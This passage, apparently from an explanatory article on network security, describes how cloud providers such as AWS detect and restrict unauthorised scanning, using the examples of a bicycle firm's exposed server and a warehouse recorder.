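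Better defaults help people who will never do any of this work, and the companies that connect them to the internet can help too. AWS runs a system that identifies unauthorised scanning across its cloud and restricts it within minutes, without customers having to do anything. If the bicycle firm's contractor had rented the forgotten server from a provider with such a system, fewer scanners would have reached the database. The warehouse recorder uses the office's own internet connection, so it would not have had that protection.
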